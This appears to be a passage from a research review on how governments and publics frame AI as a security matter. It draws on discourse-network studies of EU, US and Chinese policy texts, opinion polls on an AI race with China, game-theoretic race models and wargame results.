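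The Center for AI Safety's statement is harder to classify by counting words. It is probably the best-known warning that AI endangers everyone, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based, but it doesn't contain "humanity", "national security" or "threat". Word counts are a quick way to find passages to read, but they don't replace reading them.

### Networks of words

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used a more elaborate kind of counting on official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, covering 2023 to 2025. They built a semantic network for each, which is a map of the words that tend to appear near one another. A program moved a window of 15 words through the texts, one word at a time, and recorded which terms shared a window. For each pair of terms x and y, they then calculated the normalized pointwise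 mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they only ever appear together. Guo and Zhang dropped pairs with negative scores, but kept some links for essential words such as "AI" and "safety" based only on raw counts.

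Guo and Zhang measured a word's importance in the network mainly in two ways. Degree centrality is the share of other terms to which a term is linked. In the US network, "risk" scored highest at 0.388, with links to 19 of the 49 other terms, while "security" had links to 12. Eigenvector centrality also gives more weight to links with well-connected terms. Guo and Zhang interpret the terms that score high on this measure as a system's "execution core", meaning the points through which it exercises power.

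| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms with the highest degree centrality | High risk, AI system | Risk, AI, right | *Anquan* (safety or security), AI |
| Terms with the highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated or synthetic content, labeling |
| Closest neighbor of "safety" by NPMI | Health | Robustness | Stability |

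Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary to govern different things. In their account, the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as an engineering system whose risks each sector manages, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. They argue that this makes coordination difficult even when everyone sincerely wants "AI safety".

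The EU finding is better supported than the American one. "Health" appears 83 times in the EU texts, so there is plenty of evidence for its link with "safety", even if much of that comes from the stock phrase "health and safety". The American evidence is too thin to show that officials there understand safety as an engineering property. Because the window moves one word at a time, a single mention of a word normally falls into 15 windows. "Employment", for example, occurs 16 times in the US texts and in 240 windows. "Robustness" occurs in only 15 windows, as does "reliability", the next closest neighbor of "safety", so each word seems to appear just once.

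The "execution core" of the US network has a similar problem. "Finance" appears only six times in the texts but has the third-highest eigenvector score. A likely reason is that officials often list sectors together, as in "education, employment, finance and health". The words in such a list become neighbors and raise one another's scores. These lists are evidence that officials were thinking about the sectors, but not that power is exercised through them.

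### Do the two American studies disagree?

The leading terms in the US network are risk, rights, privacy, education and employment, and none refers to an adversary or an army. Guo and Zhang start from the premise that all three governments have already securitized AI, and they set out to explain what happened next. Their US results fit that premise poorly if securitization means accepting that there is a threat to survival.

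The choice of texts probably explains most of the difference. The only US document that Guo and Zhang name is Biden's 2023 order, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found to be mostly about risk and regulation, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found references to adversaries in other documents, mostly about national security, and Guo and Zhang name no US national security documents.

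The most common term in the frequency list for the US texts is "automated system", with 209 mentions, and "discrimination" appears 49 times, almost twice as often as "security". This civil rights vocabulary resembles that of the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, whose subtitle is about making automated systems work for the American people. The *Blueprint* may be among the texts, but this is only a guess because it came out in October 2022, just before the stated period. The count for "security" may also be too low, since Guo and Zhang combined some multiword expressions into single terms and might have counted "national security" separately.

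Genre also affects the comparison between governments. The EU's AI Act is a law that sets conditions for selling products, so it naturally gives prominence to terms such as "conformity assessment". China's Global AI Governance Initiative is a diplomatic proposal, and an American executive order gives instructions to agencies. A comparison of how governments think would ideally match laws with laws and defense strategies with defense strategies. The two American studies cannot show which language dominates in Washington overall, because neither used a representative sample of what officials write.

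### China's domestic audience

Guo and Zhang say *anquan* connects technical matters with political goals, so they call it the "super-node" of the Chinese network. It has the highest degree centrality there, but its score of 0.286 equals that of "safety" in both the EU and US networks. Betweenness centrality, the usual measure of how much a word serves as a bridge, captures how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. *Anquan* scores 0.051 on this measure, far below "R&D" (0.298) and "algorithm" (0.286). *Anquan* also means both "safety" and "security", so some of the blending that Guo and Zhang attribute to the state is a feature of the language.

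*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) is a qualitative study of official Chinese statements on AI. Zeng argues that the central government securitizes AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. China's historical anxiety about falling behind in technology, the regime's concern for its own security and tension with other great powers all make that message more persuasive. The government mostly wants energy and cooperation from people it already governs, rather than the permission to break rules that securitizing actors seek in the Copenhagen account.

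Zeng also thinks the strategy could backfire. Security language may persuade domestic actors, but it pushes policy toward an inward-looking technological nationalism that could seriously harm China's AI industry and the country's hopes of leading the field. If so, treating AI as a security issue can slow its development even where leaders want to speed it up.

Zeng's later work, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), finds that the success of OpenAI's chatbot caused alarm in China about losing ground to the United States and about what the technology might do to the ruling ideology and the regime. The government responded to the domestic danger by regulating generative AI. Both alarms are national and concern survival in some sense, but only the fear of losing ground gives a reason to hurry.

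Zeng himself argued in a 2022 book that economic priorities drive China's AI policies more than security priorities do, and that these policies are less unified than outsiders suppose. His argument is a useful check on studies that select security texts, because that selection can overstate the role of security.

### Europe and the Gulf

*The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (Mügge 2023) is a conceptual case study of the AI Act when it was still a proposal. It includes no word counts. Mügge deliberately defines "securitization" loosely, as the degree to which people put a security perspective ahead of others, such as individual rights or economic gain. This definition makes securitization much easier to find than the Copenhagen School's does.

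Mügge finds that security concerns entered AI regulation from both inside and outside Europe. Inside Europe, the European Commission proposed to ban most remote biometric identification in public, such as facial recognition, but made exceptions for the police. Abroad, American policymakers and experts presented AI as a contest with China and pressed Europe to join an alliance of like-minded countries, which would have undercut the EU's plan for its own approach. The Commission had deliberately left military AI out of the proposal, but security arguments entered the debate anyway because the same systems have civilian and military uses. When he finished the article in 2022, Mügge considered the outcome undecided.

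Two of Mügge's points complicate the critics' case. He thinks securitization can make governments more eager for multilateral agreements, because they fear an arms race. He also thinks it strengthens the EU against its member states, since trade and product rules, which the EU controls, become part of security policy. In that case authority moves toward a civilian regulator, although he expects NATO to gain influence as well. He also thinks that when officials can't judge a fast-moving technology, companies with a plausible story about security can sell them things they don't need.

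*Tracing Military AI in the EU* identifies several frames in EU discussions of military AI, not all of which favor an arms race. In one, Europe needs more AI-enabled weapons to gain a competitive edge. Another presents the arms race itself as a source of insecurity, and a third is about automation that nobody controls. Counting military terms would not distinguish between these frames.

Seloom (2025), in *Securitising AI*, examines national strategies, surveillance systems and the management of mega-events in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He argues that these governments use AI both to legitimize themselves, through a story about modernization, and as a means of control, through predictive policing and biometric surveillance. Officials in American texts mostly worry about AI or about who will have it, while the Gulf states use it against other dangers. Seloom finds that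 exceptional measures become normal in everyday administration, the kind of quiet securitization that the Paris School describes. Because he examines systems in use as well as strategies, his study provides more evidence about practice than the others do. But three monarchies with strong security services are a likely place to find this, so his result may not apply to countries with stronger courts and legislatures.

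Older evidence suggests that alarm was not universal. Turobov (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Security*, modeled perceived threats and digital capabilities in the security systems of the United States, France, Germany, Finland and Sweden from 1996 to 2019. He found neither exaggerated fear of the new technology nor carelessness about it. He also cites a 2020 review of national AI plans by Fatima and colleagues, which found that only nine plans mentioned national defense and security, while 21 acknowledged that AI systems could cause harm. Both studies' data predate ChatGPT and today's far more capable models, so they serve better as a baseline than as a description of current policy.

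### From words to acceptance

All these texts can contain securitizing moves, but few can show whether a move worked. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite this as an example of how far security thinking can go. The recommendation is a clear attempt to justify an extraordinary effort, but it doesn't show that Congress agreed.

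These documents also differ in legal force. The commissions whose language focused most on rivals could only advise, while Biden's order, which focused mainly on risk, imposed duties on developers. Counting words across such documents gives a recommendation the same weight as a rule, and could make Washington look more committed to a contest with rivals than it was in its binding decisions. Word counts could also understate that commitment, since security agencies classify much of what they write and their public documents may be the mildest.

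*How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) examines four measures, including the EU Chips Act and the Critical Raw Materials Act. It finds that the Commission won over business opponents by presenting intervention as protection for the single market. But securitization "has outpaced formal legal change" because money is short and member states disagree, so anyone relying only on the Commission's speeches would have overestimated what it could do.

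## What surveys and experiments show about the public

Surveys can show whether the public accepts the security frame. In *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson (2017) urged their field to also run experiments, in which randomly chosen groups hear different messages and then answer the same questions. They thought this could help explain why some securitizing moves succeed and others fail. Few researchers have run such experiments on AI. Pollsters often survey the public about AI, but they mostly ask about dangers and ordinary regulation, and seldom about secrecy or emergency powers.

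### An experiment on the race with China

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported the closest thing to a direct test. It was part of a survey of 2,000 Americans that they carried out through the polling firm YouGov for a center at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The other three each read a short news article, which the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes:

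- The nationalist article argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race article warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common humanity article gave the same warning, with a quote from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

All participants then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should put more money into military AI to keep up with China, at the risk of worsening the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

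Only the article quoting Musk made a clear difference. It lowered agreement with more military investment by 27 percent, according to the report. Overall, people agreed weakly with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Many evidently saw no conflict between arming against China and cooperating with it.

The nationalist article had no clear effect, but even the group without an article had just read about an arms race with China, so the article had little to add. Musk's warning had an effect and Hawking's didn't, which is puzzling because both concerned a catastrophic war. Perhaps the messenger mattered, or the result may be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and if there were no real effects, six independent comparisons would still have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one significant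 result at the usual threshold. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so somebody should repeat it.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies, so framing can change what people want done about AI, at least when the subject is energy and climate. A pilot study with 42 participants, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked about the chance of a robust US–China pause. Participants put it at 19 percent when given a scenario in which AI drives a national conflict, and 13 percent without the scenario. With so few participants, the difference could easily be noise, and the estimates don't show whether participants wanted a pause.

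Stronger evidence on how people react to a rival's technology comes from outside the United States. In *Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer (2024) used survey experiments and natural experiments in Britain, Taiwan and Israel, and found that people became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition from an adversary. He also found that Israelis responded hawkishly to threats after the Iron Dome missile defense system had made them much safer. Both results fit the critics' fear that people accept burdens they would otherwise resist when there is an enemy. But Taiwanese and Israelis live close to their adversaries, so Americans may react less strongly to a Chinese AI model.

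### Wanting the lead and wanting rules

In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent gave it at least a 6, and the same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win. But a 6 out of 10 is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as the question included no downside to leading.

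Enthusiasm for US leadership in AI looks milder when people answer in words instead of numbers. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43 percent called US leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Those who called it extremely or very important included 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, and 56 percent of people over 64 and 26 percent of those under 30. Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. A message about catching up may therefore appeal to more people than one about staying in front.

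When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and faster development, most choose safety. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition. Eighty percent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Yet 79 percent also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 percent must therefore have held both views.

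Gallup's trade-off was fairly mild, because "more slowly" doesn't have to mean losing to anyone. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a harder choice that the polling firm Change Research gave 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority still preferred stricter rules, even at the risk of ceding the lead to China. Opinion was more divided in a September Politico poll quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). In that poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on slowing down if it meant falling behind. The wording may explain the difference, since "stricter rules" sounds less drastic than a slowdown. Events between April and September could also have changed people's minds.

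Two more polls from September 2026 show how easily the same public can seem to favor either side. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults in a CBS News/YouGov survey wanted AI slowed but not stopped, and that most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Respondents who want both may have incompatible goals, or they may hope that China slows down more. The Associated Press-NORC Center asked about government priorities one at a time. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI and the protection of workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that slightly under half gave competing with China similar importance. In the same poll, 64 percent said AI was developing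 too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow.

### How the choices shape the answer

The AI Policy Institute, which TIME describes as an advocate of "a more cautious path" for AI, polled 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels in June 2026. The full questions in its *AI Toplines* (2026) show how much the answers depend on the alternatives offered. Voters preferred reviewing advanced models for serious risks to helping American companies develop AI quickly, by 69 percent to 19 percent. Later in the same questionnaire, 71 percent chose keeping AI from "America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. An advocate of caution could quote the first result and an advocate of racing the second. In both questions, the winning option mentioned attacks or enemies.

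| Poll | The choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of US leadership, with no cost attached | 72% rate it 6 or more out of 10 |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Safety rules with slower development, or the fastest development with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for the rules |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, at the risk of losing the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
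| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety review, or helping US companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% for review |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Strategic advantage over enemies, or freedom for developers | 71% to 17% for advantage |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the danger, at the risk of falling behind | Split |

The institute also asked about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, which is about as close as these polls come to an extraordinary measure. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66 percent to 21 percent. Most of those who chose the ban over no regulation apparently did so because they wanted some form of control and the question offered no other.

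Describing AI oversight in terms of security doesn't always raise public support for it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight questions about federal oversight, and testing for national security risks had the least support, at 59 percent. A formal safety review, which was justified in the questionnaire by comparison with other products that affect public safety, had 65 percent. Republicans supported the two almost equally (65 and 66 percent), but Democrats were less supportive of the national security version (56 against 64 percent). The comparison is imperfect because the national security question also described the government as already working with major AI companies and included a different objection from critics. Still, it suggests that in the United States in 2026, officials who want broad support for testing gain little by calling it national security.

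Mentioning what other countries might do had a larger effect in the Gallup survey. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39 percent of Americans supported US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. This is the best polling evidence that a rival can change what people will support. But the second question changed the situation as well as the wording, and someone who opposes starting an arms race can consistently want to respond if another country starts one.

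In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use. The researchers had expected them to be less supportive. The survey covered six military uses that varied in lethality and human control. Perhaps people who think AI is dangerous also think it is powerful, and want their own side to have it. But the survey did not try to change people's beliefs about risk, so it can't show that warnings about AI create support for weapons.

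Military AI doesn't seem to push people toward purely national solutions either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China. Participants judged packages of rules whose features varied at random, so researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. People slightly preferred international rules to national ones for AI in workplaces and policing, and the preference was clearer for military AI. This suggests that a security frame doesn't automatically make people think in terms of nation against nation.

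### Whom people want in charge

Americans don't appear eager to put the government alone in charge of AI. In the Gallup survey, 54 percent thought the government should make rules for AI companies, and 53 percent thought companies should write rules together. Vigers and Lall report that 72 percent wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48 percent wanted the government to, and 37 percent wanted each company to, so people could evidently choose more than one answer. When the AI Policy Institute offered only two options, 62 percent preferred safety standards led by the government and 24 percent preferred standards led by companies.

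Both pollsters treated "government" as a single body, so their results don't show whether people want soldiers and intelligence officers to make the decisions. Someone who wants the government to test AI might picture a civilian regulator, like the one that approves drugs, and object to the National Security Agency doing the job. A poll could measure this preference by describing the same tests to every respondent and varying only the agency that runs them.

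### The public may not be the audience

The main limit of all this evidence is that the public may not be the audience whose acceptance matters. Blair, for example, needed Parliament's agreement over Iraq more than the voters'. Singer notes that public opinion has sometimes shaped national security policy, as with the American push to reach the Moon, but the link is weak. In June 2026 only 16 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted to bar states from regulating AI, yet a year earlier the House of Representatives had voted for the failed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

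Much of the persuasion about AI seems to have taken place among officials, so a national poll would miss most of it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after ChatGPT appeared, policy circles took up the idea that AGI was imminent and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. This became a reason to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Abiri shows a similar argument in Congress, where Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race," said that America would beat China by outracing it in innovation.

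*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, who are closer to policy decisions than the general public. Of these, 87 percent had served in the US government or still did. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey between April and July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

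The survey gives little sign that security professionals naturally favor racing. Thirty-eight percent wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. In a group this small, the gap between the last two is about three people, so the "tilt toward caution" that the survey's sponsors see is slight. The answers on arms control are more telling, since 61 percent supported agreements for AI-enabled weapons and only 10 percent opposed them, even though 54 percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation with China.

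Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not survey a random sample of officials. More than 93 percent of their respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the group included current officials, former officials and outside experts. Surveys have largely not measured the views of members of Congress, who decide on laws, or company boards, who decide on product releases. Even a perfect sample would measure only personal opinions, and an official who prefers caution may still approve a faster program if she expects her superiors or China to press ahead anyway.

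## What race models and wargames show

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when expecting a rival to press ahead leads to racing. Researchers have also had people act out an AI race in role-playing games. Both methods help test whether the critics' argument about racing is coherent, though neither involves observing a real government.

### A race between two teams

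*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

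A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team doesn't care who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows its own capability or the other's, only that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. In equilibrium, neither team can do better by changing its plan alone. Because the teams face the same choice, they both choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time.

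Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because it gets s instead of s(1 − e), so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(2e)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If e rises to 1, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. The technology is the same in both cases, and the teams only mind losing more.

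In the model, enmity (e) is a number that the modeler picks. The model contains no speeches or audiences, and a given level of enmity produces the same result whether it comes from rhetoric or from a rival's real intentions. Securitization can be interpreted as a rise in e, but the model does not test this interpretation. It rests on the idea that officials who call a rival's AI a threat to the nation's survival are in effect saying that the rival's success would be a disaster.

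On that interpretation, some security warnings should make the race safer, because enmity in the model depends partly on how bad a disaster seems. Suppose leaders value their own safe win at 1, and both a rival's success and a disaster at 0, so that e = 1. If experts persuade them that a disaster would be worse, say −1, the rival's success lies halfway between the best and worst outcomes. That is equivalent to e = 0.5, and the chance of disaster in the example falls from 75 back to 50 percent. Speakers who appeal to national survival can therefore raise e by warning about a rival or lower it by warning about the technology.

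### Fewer teams and less information

With n teams, the formula becomes s = μ/(en). Enmity is multiplied by the number of teams, so halving the number of teams exactly offsets a doubling of enmity. At μ = 0.5, four teams with an enmity of 0.5 face the same 75 percent risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. A government that merged its country's AI companies into one project might therefore undo some of the harm of treating a foreign rival as an enemy.

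The model probably overstates the benefit of merging teams, because it assumes the same enmity between every pair. American companies presumably mind losing to one another less than their government minds losing to China, so merging the companies would remove only the milder rivalries.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The secrecy that security agencies bring resembles a different case, in which each team knows only its own capability, because the people running a classified program still know how good it is. The finding is therefore not an argument for that secrecy. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

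| What each team knows | μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | μ = 0.5, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Only its own | 78% | 83% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Compared with openness, secrecy raises the risk in the first column, makes no difference in the second and lowers it in the third. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but it can then win only if the other team is even weaker. When both capabilities are known, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which could raise enmity.

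In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made room for luck. Two states compete, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

P(i wins) = exp(mkᵢ) / [exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)]

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when m = 1 and a 65 percent chance when m = 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting gives a bigger advantage. In a simulation with high enmity, openness was safer than secrecy until m reached about 6, and above that secrecy was safer. Higher enmity never made states choose more safety, whatever they knew about each other.

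A security frame can also lead to a race by making AI seem more decisive. To claim that a few months' lead in AI will settle the balance of power is to claim that decisiveness, m, is high. Leaders who believe this have a reason to cut corners even if they are no more hostile to the rival than before. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger. Their example was the excitement over language models, which looks better founded now than it did in 2023.

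Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built quickly to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. The later buildup fits their model less well, because the United States kept building after it knew it was ahead and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. By then it was also mostly stockpiling a weapon it already had, which the article treats as a different kind of race.

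Aschenbrenner hopes that a long lead would leave time for caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* supports him with a model in which a laggard that is only moderately hostile leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing research on such gaps, report that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A long American lead could therefore make China more reckless if Chinese leaders believed that losing would be fatal. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal that might prevent this, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Agencies whose job is to keep discoveries from the rival would be reluctant to make that deal.

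### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two premises of those who want to race and argues that racing is still self-defeating. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over every state without it. The other is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.

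If both premises hold, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, as Futerman also warned in his reply to Aschenbrenner. Katzke and Futerman add that secrecy would offer little protection, because the project would need enormous data centers that are hard to hide. The rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

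A state that avoids war could still lose control of the AI it builds. AI would give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for others to copy it or intervene, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman say the premises make loss of control both more likely and more damaging, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it, whether company executives or intelligence officers, a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. A coup would become much easier, and the public would have had no say in a project that officials ran quickly and in secret. Racing therefore conflicts with its advocates' usual stated aim of protecting liberal democracy.

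Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, shown here for the state choosing a row, are:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

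The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that figure were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other side would hold back. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and no amount of trust would help. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to those who favor racing and rejects it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Someone who expects to win without a war and then keep control of the AI will choose a high figure, so the disagreement is about how likely the three dangers are, and calling the game a trust dilemma doesn't resolve it.

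Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state races. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. So it builds, accepting a 10 percent risk to humanity to avoid a larger risk to itself. This is close to what Sears feared from national narratives. The 20 percent is an estimate of China's intentions, and a security frame could do the most harm there if it is exaggerated and the most good if it is accurate.

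*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers the most serious reply. It grants that failure would be catastrophic for everyone, but argues that the fear of coming second can keep players racing however large the catastrophe. If a state is sure that its rival will go ahead, holding back alone gives up the chance of winning and offers little protection, because a shared disaster would hurt the state no matter who caused it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue the opposite, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

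Katzke and Futerman see verification as the way to change such expectations. They admit that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspectors would learn too much. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to distinguish, since it would need the very largest data centers. But companies also use very large data centers for commercial models, and a commercial model could turn out to be more capable than its developers planned. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make verification harder.

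In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same threat of attack but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They think states are already deterred from bidding for dominance because rivals can sabotage a destabilizing AI project fairly easily, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It treats AI as a security matter and favors restraint in the most dangerous projects, though they also want states to compete by strengthening their economies and militaries with AI. If the two sides disagree about which projects are destabilizing, the threat of sabotage could start a war instead of preventing one.

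### Acting out the race

Wargames can include confusion, bluffing and domestic politics, which models leave out. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, report on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. Every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort before it learns what the others have done, and it can keep some moves secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice, and a final roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

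Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Hosts included think tanks, university courses, student groups and AI companies, and at least 39 sessions included experts in AI or its governance.

At the final decision, facilitators nearly always offered the team with the most advanced AI the option of delaying its release for safety reasons, and no team took it. Many of these players knew the risks well and had argued for safety earlier in the game. Some groups paused development earlier, and their games tended to end better.

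Companies raced one another even when governments left them alone, so racing did not require a security contest. Players portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. In most games, though, governments backed companies as proxies, and in a large minority the states competed directly. In quite a few, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Katzke and Futerman cite this game as evidence that a race leads to war, so their argument and the game are not independent evidence for that claim. They also describe the attacks as "direct military conflict", but the example Gruetzemacher and colleagues give is a cyber operation. Armed conflict occurred in some games, and in about a third of the most recent ones the supply of chips was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a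 race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

The games varied in who ended up in charge. Chinese teams found it easy to nationalize their companies. American teams more often formed a partnership in which the government provided protection and the company frequently kept the final say over releasing the AI. State control combined with an international agreement gave the best chance of a good ending. But few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build AI jointly, and when one did, at least one party with substantial research capacity usually broke it in secret. This suggests that understanding a trust dilemma may not be enough for players to resolve it.

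Gruetzemacher and colleagues favor more state involvement, including some of the control that critics fear, partly because they have watched companies race without it. They recommend that governments treat AI as comparable in importance to national security, "though not necessarily framed as such", and prepare early for possible nationalization, with safeguards.

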